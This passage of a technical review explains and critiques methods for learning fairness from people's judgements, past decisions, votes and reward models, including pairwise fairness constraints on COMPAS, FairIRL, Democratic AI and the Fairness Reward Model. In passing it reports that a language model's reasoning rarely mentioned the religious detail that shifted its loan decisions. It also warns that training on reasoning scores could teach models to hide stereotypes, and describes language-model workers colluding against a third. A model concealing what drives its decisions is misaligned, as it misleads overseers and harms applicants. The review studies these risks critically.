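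Suppose 60% of stakeholders want Alice treated at least as well as Bob, but the classifier gives Bob a 70% chance of a loan and Alice 45%. If the allowed difference, γ, is 0.05, the actual difference of 0.25 exceeds it by 0.20. Multiplying this excess by 0.6, the share of stakeholders, gives 0.12. If there are ten pairs, this one adds 0.12/10 = 0.012 to the average weighted excess, which η limits.

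As in FARO, the multiplier on each constraint rises while the classifier violates it. Each round produces a new classifier, and the final system picks one of them at random for each decision. The system's probability of each outcome is therefore exactly the average of the classifiers' probabilities, which averaging the weights of neural networks does not guarantee. Jung and colleagues prove that this system comes close to the best possible accuracy and nearly satisfies the constraints if a subroutine can solve an ordinary weighted classification problem in every round.

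They also prove that fairness on the sampled pairs carries over to new people. Define the fairness loss as the average weighted excess over γ. For n people and m random pairs, the probability that any classifier's loss on the sample differs from its loss in the population by more than 2ε is at most

8 · (2en/d)^(dk) · e^(−nε²/32) + (2en/d)^(dk′) · e^(−8mε²)

where k = ln(2n²)/(8ε²) + 1, k′ = 2 · ln(2m)/ε² + 1, and d measures how flexible the type of classifier is. The exponential terms eventually dominate, so the probability goes to zero as the data grow. But for a linear rule on nine features (d = 10) and ε = 0.05, the bound drops below 1 only with about 6.5 billion people and 170 million pairs. Worst-case bounds of this kind are usually very pessimistic, so the method may need far less data, but the theorem gives no assurance at a realistic scale.

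Jung and colleagues recruited 43 undergraduates and showed each one 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students saw each defendant's age, sex, race and criminal history, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They judged only whether the two should receive equal predictions, so the study did not test the options for saying that one person should be treated at least as well as the other. Their answers produced 1,432 constraints in total.

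Without constraints, the best classifier had an error rate of about 32%. Under the strictest constraints, the error rate rose to 50%, no better than guessing. Some students' constraints allowed a large reduction in unfairness for a slight loss of accuracy, while others' allowed almost no reduction without a larger loss. The number of constraints explained part of this difference, and its correlation with the error rate was 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But even among students with about 16 constraints each, error rates varied by nearly 8 percentage points, so it also matters which pairs people want treated alike.

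When Jung and colleagues combined all the constraints and let the algorithm choose which to violate, it reached the unconstrained error rate with an average violation of about 25%. Most of the students' constraints therefore didn't reduce accuracy. All these results come from the classifiers' training data, and they don't show whether the students would have considered the classifiers fair for new defendants. Jung and colleagues also stress that the students, unlike the defendants, had no stake in the outcome.

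### What the designer still decides

Metric elicitation requires the designer to list the groups before the first question. The groups can't overlap, so a designer who lists men and women can't also list racial groups without splitting them by gender.

The designer also chooses which rates the formula contains. Hiranandani and colleagues use error rates, which inherit any prejudice in the recorded outcomes. Error rates also cannot express a preference for demographic parity when base rates differ. In the earlier selection problem, the perfect selector makes no errors in either group, so both the linear and quadratic formulas give it a penalty of zero under any weights. Neither formula can represent the answers of a person who prefers to take 35 people from each group. The algorithm will still return weights, without checking whether they fit those answers. The 2022 paper lists the fixed form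 of the measure as a limitation, along with the unanswered question of who should do the comparing.

To learn fairness from judgements about individuals, the designer chooses which facts about each person to show, what type of classifier to train, and how large γ and η should be, but doesn't need to specify groups, error rates or a formula for fairness. The version Jung and colleagues propose also gives each stakeholder's judgement equal weight. The constraints concern only how people are treated relative to one another, so a classifier that rejects everyone satisfies all of them. Only the accuracy objective rules it out, and accuracy again depends on recorded outcomes, which in the COMPAS data are new arrests.

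## Learning fairness from past decisions and from votes

Metric elicitation needs people who will answer hundreds of questions. Blandin and Kash designed FairIRL to infer the weights in a fairness formula from decisions already on record instead, such as those of the admissions board in their example. The name refers to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

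Developers can use people's votes instead of a fairness formula. In Democratic AI, a 2022 DeepMind project, people played a game under two rules for sharing money and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers trained a system to design rules that would win such votes.

### How FairIRL finds the weights

FairIRL summarizes any set of decisions as a list of features, such as its accuracy and its parity score, which is 1 minus the gap in selection rates. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The expert is the person or system that made the recorded decisions, and the aim is to find weights for which the best classifier has the same features as the expert. The algorithm has five steps:

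1. Compute the expert's features.
2. Create a random classifier and compute its features.
3. Treat each list of features as a point in space. Find the boundary that separates the expert's point from the classifiers' points by the widest margin. The direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the expert, gives the weights.
4. Find the classifier that earns the highest reward under these weights, and add its point to the others.
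5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the margin is close to zero or starts to grow. Keep the weights with the smallest margin.

In the earlier selection problem, 50 of the 100 people in Group 1 and 20 of the 100 in Group 2 are qualified. Suppose the expert is a board that selects the best 35 from each group. Its accuracy is 0.85 and its parity score is 1. The random classifier tosses a coin for each person, so its accuracy is 0.5 and its parity score is also 1. The two differ only in accuracy, so the first weight on parity is zero.

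| Round | Accuracy weight | Parity weight | Best classifier | Accuracy | Parity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Perfect selector | 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.86 | Equal numbers from each group | 0.85 | 1 |

In the second round, the boundary must separate the board from both the coin toss and the perfect selector, which shifts most of the weight to parity. The best classifier then has the same feature values as the board, so the loop stops. With only these two features, taking 50 from each group would match the board as well as taking 35. Blandin and Kash use 12 features, including each group's selection rate, which would distinguish the two.

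Step 4 uses linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints. A gap between groups is an absolute value, which isn't linear, but a linear program can handle −|a − b| because it is the smaller of a − b and b − a. Predictive parity, which requires equal precision in every group, doesn't fit because the classifier affects both the numerator and the denominator of precision.

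The record also contains true outcomes that the expert didn't know when deciding. A program with access to them could find a perfectly accurate classifier, and the expert's honest mistakes would then look deliberate. FairIRL prevents this by requiring the same decision for people with the same observed characteristics, whatever their outcomes.

### Three tests with algorithms as experts

Blandin and Kash used four fairness algorithms as experts. Two adjust a classifier's decisions, one to achieve demographic parity and the other equal opportunity. The third reduces violations of equalized odds. The fourth, bounded group loss, is designed to keep each group's prediction error below a limit. The sensitive attribute was race.

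The first experiment tested whether FairIRL could recover the experts' preferences on Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. Each of 25 trials drew 25,000 records and used 40% to train the experts, 30% to record their decisions and 30% for evaluation. The weight on parity was prominent for the parity expert, and the weight on equal opportunity was high for the equal-opportunity expert. For the equalized-odds expert, the weights on the two gaps that make up equalized odds stood out. Bounded group loss produced no clear pattern.

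FairIRL was compared with behavioural cloning, which trains a classifier to copy the expert's decisions directly. On a range of fairness measures, FairIRL's classifiers came closer than the clones to the first three experts, but slightly less close to the bounded group loss expert. Blandin and Kash interpret the last result as a strategic choice that improves other kinds of fairness, but the task was to reproduce the expert's preferences. A more likely explanation is that a weighted sum can't represent a limit, because it keeps rewarding lower error after the limit has been met.

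In the second test, FairIRL learned weights from decisions about incomes in Massachusetts and used them to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. It again came closer than cloning to experts trained on the Mississippi data, except on predictive parity and its counterpart for negative decisions under the equalized-odds and bounded-group-loss experts. This comparison favours FairIRL because its final classifiers were trained on Mississippi data, including people's true incomes, while the clones were trained only on Massachusetts data. Comparing FairIRL with classifiers trained on Mississippi data with equal weights would have better tested whether the learned weights matter.

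The third test transferred weights from Adult to Boston Housing, where the task is to predict whether a district's home values are above the median. A clone can't be transferred this way because the two datasets describe different things. FairIRL's classifiers performed much like the parity and equal-opportunity experts trained on the housing data, and reasonably well for the other two experts. This is encouraging evidence that weights can transfer, but the test included no competing method and classified districts rather than people.

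### Different weights can explain the same decisions

Blandin and Kash acknowledge that several sets of weights may explain an expert's decisions equally well, which researchers call non-identifiability. Some cases are harmless. For example, a group's positive and negative rates always add up to 1, so adding 0.5 to the weights on both raises every classifier's reward by 0.5 and changes no decision.

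Other cases matter when the weights are used in a new setting. Suppose the board in the selection problem takes exactly the 70 qualified people. If the reward has only two terms, accuracy with a weight of 1 and parity, any parity weight below 0.5 explains this choice, including 0.1 and 0.4.

Suppose a second programme has the same qualification rates, but Group 2 makes up only 20% of the applicants. Admitting more of Group 2 until both groups have a selection rate of 50% lowers accuracy by only 6 points. With a parity weight of 0.1, the reward is 0.97 for the perfect selector and 0.94 for equal selection rates. With a weight of 0.4, the rewards are 0.88 and 0.94. The same record therefore supports opposite policies in the second programme, depending on the weight. More decisions from the first programme wouldn't show which policy to choose, but decisions from programmes with other mixes of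 applicants might.

If the expert is a board that favours one group, FairIRL can learn a positive weight on that group's selection rate and repeat the favouritism in a new setting. The tests don't show how often this would happen with real committees, since all the experts were algorithms with known objectives. Real records are also less complete. FairIRL needs everyone's true outcome, but a university never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

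### Outperforming the people who decided

FairIRL's classifiers sometimes scored better than the experts on the experts' own fairness measures. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) makes outperforming human decision-makers the goal. It treats human decisions as imperfect attempts to be accurate and fair, and trains a classifier to beat them on several measures at once. A classifier is γ-superhuman if it matches or beats a share γ of the human decision sets on every measure.

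Training minimizes a quantity called subdominance. For a measure such as the error rate or the parity gap, where lower is better, it is

max(0, α · (classifier's value − human's value) + β)

Here β is the margin by which the classifier must beat the human decisions on each measure, and α sets how fast the penalty grows. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.01. The human decisions have an error rate of 20% and a parity gap of 15 points, and the classifier has an error rate of 18% and a gap of 16 points. Its penalty is 0 for errors and 0.02 for the gap. Lowering the error rate further wouldn't reduce the total, but narrowing the gap to 14 points would bring it to zero. With a weighted sum, by contrast, enough extra accuracy can make up for a wider gap.

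The approach works only if the human decisions leave room for improvement, because no classifier can improve on every measure when those decisions are already on the Pareto frontier. It also offers no protection on measures the designer leaves out. As Blandin and Kash point out, it doesn't recover the decision-makers' objectives, so it has no weights to transfer to a new domain.

### A sharing rule trained to win votes

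Imitating experts requires somebody to decide who the experts are. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) relied on the people affected instead. Participants played an investment game in groups of four. In every round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same smaller amount, or 10 coins in the equal version. Each player chose how many coins to keep and put the rest into a public fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

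Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three standard rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Basis for payment | Richer player | Each poorer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

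Each rule also affects how much people contribute. Under equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, and contributions fell over time. The liberal egalitarian rule discourages the richer player from contributing. If all four contribute everything, each receives 8.8 coins, but the richer player could have kept 10 by contributing nothing. If that player withdraws, the others receive only 6.4 each. In the experiments, richer players' contributions stayed flat under this rule when the others had only 2 or 4 coins.

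Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. A reinforcement learning system then designed a rule to win the simulated players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, the strongest of the standard ones. The chance of a vote for rule A over rule B was

P(vote for A) = σ(1.4 · (pay under A − pay under B))

where pay is the player's payout in each round divided by their coins, added up over ten rounds. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a player's own relative payout as the reward. It contains no term for equality or for what anyone else receives.

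The resulting rule was close to liberal egalitarian, since it paid people according to the share of their coins they contributed. But it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. This penalty gave the richer player a reason to keep contributing.

### How people voted

New participants played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, then voted on which to use in a final paid block. The preprint by Koster and colleagues breaks down the results by how many coins the three poorer players had. The table gives the learned rule's percentage of the vote. The "rational" rule was trained the same way, but with simulated players who maximized their own earnings instead of imitating people.

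| Coins of the other three | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | "Rational" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 62 | 44 | 55 |
| 4 | 70 | 67 | 52 | 51 |
| 6 | 63 | 58 | 58 | 67 |
| 8 | 69 | 58 | 51 | 64 |
| 10 | 71 | 60 | 65 | 48 |
| All | 66 | 61 | 55 | 57 |

The learned rule beat all four rivals overall, but its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was only 54.5% to 45.5%. It did best when everyone started with the same amount. Where inequality was greatest, more people voted for the liberal egalitarian rule.

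Koster and colleagues also tested the learned rule against human referees. They recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In the game with 10 coins against 4, the learned rule received 62.4% of the votes. The referees were more reluctant than the rule to give the richer player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for contributing most of what they had. The system had practised on thousands of simulated games, but the referees had practised on only a few.

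### Whether a vote measures fairness

Participants had real money at stake and had experienced both rules, so their votes are better evidence than opinions about a hypothetical system. But they were voting on which rule to play under again, and were asked separately which referee was fairer. According to the preprint, their fairness judgments predicted their votes, but their judgments of which referee would leave them individually better off were far stronger predictors. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly, though not entirely, self-interested.

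Players also knew how many coins they had when they voted. If they had voted before finding out, even a purely selfish player would have had a reason to consider both positions. The learned rule's 54.5% of the vote therefore shows that slightly more people wanted to keep it, but doesn't establish that a majority considered it fairer.

The voting formula also favors poorer players. One extra coin raises relative payout by 0.25 for a player with 4 coins and by 0.1 for a player with 10, so it wins more votes when it goes to the poorer player. Koster and colleagues chose relative payout because it had best predicted votes in pilot studies. Even so, the rule favors poorer players partly because of a choice made before training.

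In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) removed that choice by learning the voting model from data on all four players' coins, contributions and payouts. They also used no rival rule. People played two games under the same rule, initially a random one, and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only in how people behaved. The researchers then trained a new version of the rule against copies of itself to win simulated votes, and repeated the cycle seven times with new participants.

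The process arrived at a similar rule with 1,242 games instead of 4,809. This suggests that the original result didn't depend on the hand-picked voting formula. The new rule won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, but the p-value was just under 0.06, so its lead is uncertain. Both studies came from the same research group and used the same game, so this is a useful check but not an independent replication.

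A later experiment separated approval from earnings. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a system to maximize players' total earnings from a shared pool that could run dry. They then wrote a simpler rule that imitated an early version of the system. It mixes equal shares, with weight w, and shares proportional to each player's last contribution, with weight 1 − w:

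w = (pool / 200)²²

A full pool of 200 units is divided equally, but w is only 0.32 at 190 units and 0.10 at 180. In a final comparison with 80 groups per rule, a retrained system produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but divided them less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and were more willing to play under it again. However, they had been told how the simple rule worked, but only what the retrained system's goal was. Their ratings may therefore reflect the explanation as much as the more equal earnings.

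### What majority approval leaves out

A vote count is insensitive to how badly the losers do. Suppose rule A lowers a player's pay by 30% of their coins in every round, or 3 over the whole game. The formula gives them a 1.5% chance of voting for A. Doubling the loss reduces this to 0.02%, which lowers the designer's expected vote count by only about 0.015. Giving an undecided player an extra 0.5 over the game raises it by 0.17. A system trained on votes can therefore gain from taking more from someone whose vote it has already lost, even though this would lower the egalitarian minimum.

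In the investment game, the richer player had some protection because the three poorer players needed the richer player's coins. The "rational" rule paid mainly the poorer players, and the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. This protection depended on wealth, so a poor minority would not have it.

Suppose three players have 10 coins each and a fourth has 2. If everyone contributes everything, the liberal egalitarian rule pays each player 12.8 coins. A rule that shares the fund among only the three richer players pays them 17.1 each, and still pays them 16 each if the fourth player stops contributing. If all four players vote for the rule that pays them more, the second rule wins by three votes to one. Koster and colleagues tested only games in which most players were disadvantaged or all were equal. They argue that this matches real income distributions,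 but acknowledge that the method could favour a majority over a minority elsewhere.

A simulation in *LLM Economist* (2025) produced such an outcome among three workers played by language models. The workers elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by several of the same researchers, adds that the result depends on whose votes the designer collects. Democratic AI used online workers in the UK and the US. Voting also leaves out deliberation, through which people might change their minds or compromise. Participants who know their behaviour will train a rule may also try to steer it. The original experiment removed the incentive for strategic voting in the final choice by selecting each rule with probability equal to its vote share, but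 this doesn't prevent people from trying to influence the training data.

Koster and colleagues suggest adding protection for minorities to the training objective, much as laws protect them in a democracy. In their preprint, they mention hard or soft fairness constraints as one way to do this. The designer would then have to choose which groups to protect and how strongly, even though voting was supposed to replace such decisions.

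## Reward models trained to score bias in text

Comparisons, past decisions and votes are slow to collect because they have to come from people. Some researchers instead ask a language model which texts are biased, then train a small reward model on its answers. General-purpose reward models are a poor substitute for such a scorer because many prefer stereotyped text, as *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found for gender and occupation.

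Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, train a reward model to score the written reasoning behind a decision. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026), in *BiasGRPO*, train one to score finished text and use its scores to train a language model. Neither group collected its training labels from people, so each reward model's standard of fairness comes largely from the models that labelled its training data.

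### How the Fairness Reward Model works

Language models often answer more accurately if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. Taking the most common answer from many chains can improve accuracy further, but this won't remove a stereotype that most of the chains share. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models more or less biased overall. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) attributes the disagreement to studies measuring different kinds of fairness on different tasks.

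The Fairness Reward Model (FRM) gives fairer chains more weight in the vote. Hall and colleagues built and used it in five steps:

1. Four Llama models wrote chains of thought for 4,395 questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark.
2. GPT-4o-mini labelled each of 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. Its instructions were to look for stereotypes, assumptions based on group membership, and preconceptions about a group. It labelled 53,500 steps biased.
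3. A Llama model with one billion parameters learned to predict these labels.
4. For each new decision, a language model writes 32 chains. FRM gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and a chain's score, r, is the average over its steps.
5. The chains vote, and those with higher scores count for more.

The labels apply to single steps rather than pairs, so the training doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. If f is the network's output for a step, the loss is −log σ(f) when the label is "unbiased" and −log(1 − σ(f)) when it is "biased". The step's score, σ(f), therefore estimates the probability that GPT-4o-mini would label the step unbiased.

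The weight of chain k in the vote is

wₖ = e^(rₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the fairness score affects each chain's weight. At a very high temperature all chains have equal weight, and at a very low one only the highest-scoring chain affects the result.

In an example from Hall and colleagues, a model must predict whether a defendant is at high or low risk of reoffending. In one chain, the model calls race a neutral factor, points to the lack of prior charges and answers "low". The four steps score 0.968, 0.938, 0.898 and 0.919, an average of 0.931. In another, it cites high reoffending rates among young Black men and answers "high". Those steps score 0.410, 0.894, 0.894 and 0.598, an average of 0.6987. The ratio of the first chain's weight to the second's is e^(0.2323/τ). The last column of the table is calculated as if each of the 32 chains resembled one of these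 two.

| Temperature | Weight of the fairer chain relative to the other | Fairer chains needed to win a vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 0.01 | about 12 billion | 1 |

FRM doesn't check facts. The first chain describes the defendant as a juvenile, but the second gives his age as 21. If the second is right, the winning chain relies partly on a mistake, and FRM scored the step containing it at 0.90.

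Averaging also dilutes a biased step in a long chain. If the second chain had four additional neutral steps scoring 0.9 each, its average would rise to 0.80. At a temperature of 0.2, the first chain would then have 1.9 times the second chain's weight instead of 3.2 times.

### Results on defendants, comments and biographies

On BBQ questions held back from training, FRM's weighted vote was on average more than 25 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. Hall and colleagues then used the same scorer, without retraining it, on three other tasks: predicting a defendant's risk of reoffending (COMPAS), deciding whether to remove an online comment (Civil Comments), and identifying a person's occupation from a short biography (Bias in Bios). Llama-3.2-3B generated the chains at a temperature of 0.2.

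| Task | Groups compared | Reported reduction in error-rate gaps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 25–75% (false positives) | No significant loss |
| Civil Comments | Comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations | Up to 40% | About 4 points higher |
| Bias in Bios | Women and men | More than 20% | No significant loss |

The largest equalized-odds gap was between comments that mention Christians and comments that mention Muslims. It exceeded 60 points with an ordinary vote, and FRM reduced it by more than 10 points. Hall and colleagues add the differences in true-positive and false-positive rates to get this gap, so it can be as high as 200 points. In this setting, an ordinary vote among 32 chains was less fair than a single chain, which supports the worry that voting can reinforce a shared bias. Prompting the model to be fair narrowed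 some gaps but greatly reduced accuracy.

FRM also helped with chains from Mistral-7B, which supplied none of its training data. Gender gaps on Bias in Bios fell by about a third. On COMPAS, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the equalized-odds gap shrank, but the equal-opportunity gap was wider than with a majority vote. The equalized-odds gap is the sum of the true-positive gap, which equal opportunity measures, and the false-positive gap, so it can shrink even when the true-positive gap grows. For example, if the true-positive gap grows from 5 to 10 points and the false-positive gap falls from 20 to 8, the sum falls from 25 to 18. Treatment then becomes more equal among defendants who did not reoffend but less equal among those who did.

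For Mistral, Hall and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01 and don't explain why. At that setting the highest-scoring chain nearly always determines the answer by itself, so the procedure differs from the weighted vote they used with Llama. They also compared four temperatures on the same tasks they report as tests. Lowering the temperature from 0.8 to 0.2 narrowed the gaps on all three tasks, but lowering it further to 0.01 didn't help on Civil Comments. If they chose the settings after seeing such results, the reported gains are somewhat inflated.

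They also tried other ways of training the scorer. Labelling whole chains by whether they reached BBQ's correct answer made both gaps on COMPAS worse. Copying that label to every step worked better, but not as well as FRM. Training on GPT-4o-mini's labels for whole chains worked about as well as training on its step labels on COMPAS, but the results were more than 10 points less fair on Civil Comments. The small Llama model without fairness training was worse on both fairness and accuracy. These comparisons are good evidence that the step labels help, but they don't show whether training a separate scorer is better than having GPT-4o-mini score the chains directly, which would cost more per decision.

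### How reliable the labels are

Three of the paper's authors each labelled a sample of 100 steps to check GPT-4o-mini's labels. The model agreed with them 75% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but labels would often match by chance because most steps are unbiased. Two labellers who each marked a random 79% of steps as unbiased, the share in the training data, would agree 67% of the time.

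Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The average kappa was 0.61 between the human labellers but only 0.23 between them and GPT-4o-mini, and for one of the three labellers, kappa with GPT-4o-mini was 0.07. GPT-4o-mini's labels therefore carry some information about bias, as the results on the three tasks confirm, but they are a weak guide even to what these three people considered biased.

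Some of the disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and the human labellers followed a pattern. GPT-4o-mini sometimes flagged a step just because it named a group, even when the step only repeated the question. It missed implicit bias that depended on context. It also accepted invented evidence, such as a step that gave people stereotypically gendered emotional states and caring roles that the text never mentioned. Sometimes it labelled a step biased when the human labellers found it only incoherent.

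The first two errors both push a scorer that learns them to favour chains that avoid mentioning groups, whether or not the reasoning is fair. FRM doesn't do this consistently, since it gave 0.968 to the step that called race a neutral factor.

### A stereotype mentioned and a stereotype used

Hall and colleagues describe one clear failure, involving two chains of reasoning about a Black defendant with one prior charge. Both begin with the claim that Black defendants reoffend more often. According to the paper, the first chain includes this claim but bases its answer of "low risk" on other grounds, while the second uses the claim to reach "high risk". Yet the reward model gives them nearly the same score, 0.7443 for the first and 0.7450 for the second.

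At a temperature of 0.2, a difference of 0.0007 gives the second chain only 0.4% more weight. The order may also be wrong, because the step scores printed for the second chain average 0.7431, although the total may include a final step whose score isn't shown. The more important problem is that FRM gives the two chains almost the same score.

The step scores show why:

| Step | First chain | Second chain |
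|---|---|---|
| States that Black defendants reoffend more | 0.406 | 0.384 |
| Discusses the charges | 0.855, 0.848 | 0.918, 0.873 |
| Weighs race or "demographic factors" with other evidence | 0.868 | 0.690, 0.851 |

FRM penalizes the opening statement in both chains, but not the final steps that bring race into the assessment. The first chain is more biased than the paper suggests, because its last step lists the defendant's race among the factors in the assessment. That step scored higher than either of the chain's steps about the charges. FRM seems to detect a stereotype when a step states it outright, but often not when a later step relies on it.

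One possible cause is the imbalance in FRM's step labels, 79% of which are "unbiased". *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that step scorers, used mostly for mathematics and similar tasks, often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because most steps in their training data are correct.

Asking the labelling model how much a stereotype influences the reasoning might also help. The judging instructions in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) use a scale from 1 to 100, with low scores for stereotypes that have limited influence on the reasoning and the highest for those that drive it. Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, similarly ask a judge how far each step relies on a stereotype instead of on the evidence. They use the scores while the model is still reasoning, and once the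 scores so far give enough reason to suspect bias, the system inserts a reminder to reconsider.

Kim and colleagues also tried a cheaper score that needs no judge:

b = max(0, P(stereotyped answer) − P("unknown"))

The probabilities are the model's own, measured after each step. This score fails when the evidence supports the stereotyped answer. In one BBQ question, the text states that a son had been caught drinking and driving. The model repeated this fact and received the worst possible score of 1. After the reminder, it changed its correct answer to "unknown". On disambiguated questions across all nine BBQ categories, reminders triggered by this score changed 3,112 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 761 wrong answers.

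Reminders lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on disambiguated questions from 92.1% to 90.1% when the judge triggered them, and to 82.9% when they came at fixed intervals. But the judge's reminders also brought little benefit on ambiguous questions. Accuracy there rose from 94.0% to 95.2% when GPT-4o-mini judged itself, and fell to 93.7% with an independent judge.

### Bias that never appears in the reasoning

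Even a reward model that scored text perfectly would miss some bias, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal what influenced its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications to find details that shifted a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely mentioned. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. When the religious detail changed the decision, the reasoning mentioned it only 12.4% of the time. In one case, the model called an applicant's debts too high in one version of the application and acceptable in the other, although the finances were identical.

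Nothing in either explanation would lower its FRM score. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that FRM is less likely to detect biases that are visible only in statistics. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* and found a correlation of less than 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers. FRM did narrow gaps in actual decisions, so some of the bias in its three tasks must have been visible in the text.

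Hall and colleagues suggest using FRM's scores in reinforcement learning as a next step. This would be riskier than reweighting finished chains, because the reward would rise when the policy left a stereotype out of its reasoning, even if the stereotype still affected the decision. Training could therefore make the bias harder to find.

### BiasGRPO: from ranked sentences to a reward

Reddy and colleagues train a policy on bias scores for its responses rather than its reasoning. They began with 2,930 sentences from three stereotype datasets, BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and arranged them in 9,000 overlapping sets of four. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet took turns picking the most and least biased sentence in each set.

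This method, best-worst scaling, is efficient because the two picks settle five of the six comparisons among four sentences, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. It also avoids asking annotators for numerical scores, which they tend to give inconsistently.

An algorithm then converts the picks into scores using Luce's choice model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. Each sentence i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance of picking it from a set is

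P(i) = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

The algorithm finds the strengths that best fit the picks, and Reddy and colleagues rescale them to a scale from 0 (most biased) to 1 (least biased). A sentence about a chess player's strategic play scored 0.96, one calling a parking attendant an inattentive parent scored 0.61, and one calling Arab people violent scored 0. A RoBERTa network with about 100 million parameters learned to predict these scores and became the reward model.

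The policy was Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier RLHF training. For each prompt it wrote four responses, and GRPO turned their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the policy learns from the least biased response even when all four are bad. But rewards of 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.92 produce the same advantages. The reward model's final mean squared error was 0.006, a typical error of about 0.08, so the differences of 0.01 that GRPO magnifies are mostly noise.

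### Results against DPO and PPO

Reddy and colleagues compared GRPO with two other methods. DPO learned from fixed pairs of good and bad responses, without the reward model. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, used the reward model but measured each response against a prediction from a second network, called a critic. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure the toxicity of the policy's text, so lower scores are better. They used only the ambiguous questions from BBQ. TruthfulQA tests knowledge of common misconceptions.

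| Benchmark | Original | DPO | PPO | GRPO, groups of 2 | GRPO, groups of 4 | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD toxicity | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| BBQ accuracy (%) | 27.5 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 37.8 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | 38.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 41.4 |

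GRPO with groups of four clearly reduced toxicity, and the differences from DPO and PPO were statistically significant. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's comparison of responses within each group. But larger groups also mean more responses per prompt, so GRPO had more text to learn from than PPO. A fair test would give both methods the same number of responses.

The BBQ results are much weaker than they look. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score 33%, and only the version with groups of eight did better. The test also leaves out the disambiguated questions, so it can't distinguish a less biased policy from one that just answers "unknown" more often. Some of the reward model's training sentences came from BBQ, so it isn't an independent test.

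The gain on BBQ also did not carry over to a second model. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, GRPO again reduced toxicity, but BBQ accuracy fell from 48.7% to 47.2%, a bigger drop than under DPO or PPO. They suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this type. Overall, the results support using BiasGRPO to make text less hostile, but not yet to reduce stereotyped inferences.

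### What a correlation of 0.47 means

Reddy and colleagues checked the reward model itself by comparing its scores with those of Perspective API, a Google tool for rating online comments. On 1,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, the reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the tool's "identity attack" scores. The best of five other scorers reached 0.38.

If the scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.47 means that the two scores put roughly two in three pairs of texts in the same order, compared with one in two for guessing. The sample contained equal numbers of texts from four levels of toxicity, which makes them easier to order. During training, the reward model ranks four responses to the same prompt, which are likely to be much more alike.

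A higher correlation wouldn't necessarily be better, though. An identity attack is a hostile remark about a group, but a stereotype can be polite, such as a suggestion that daughters become nurses. A good detector of stereotypes should therefore disagree with Perspective API fairly often, and the comparison can't distinguish these disagreements from errors. It also produced a suspicious result for Detoxify, a widely used toxicity detector, whose correlation of −0.18 would mean that it tended to rate more hostile texts as less toxic.

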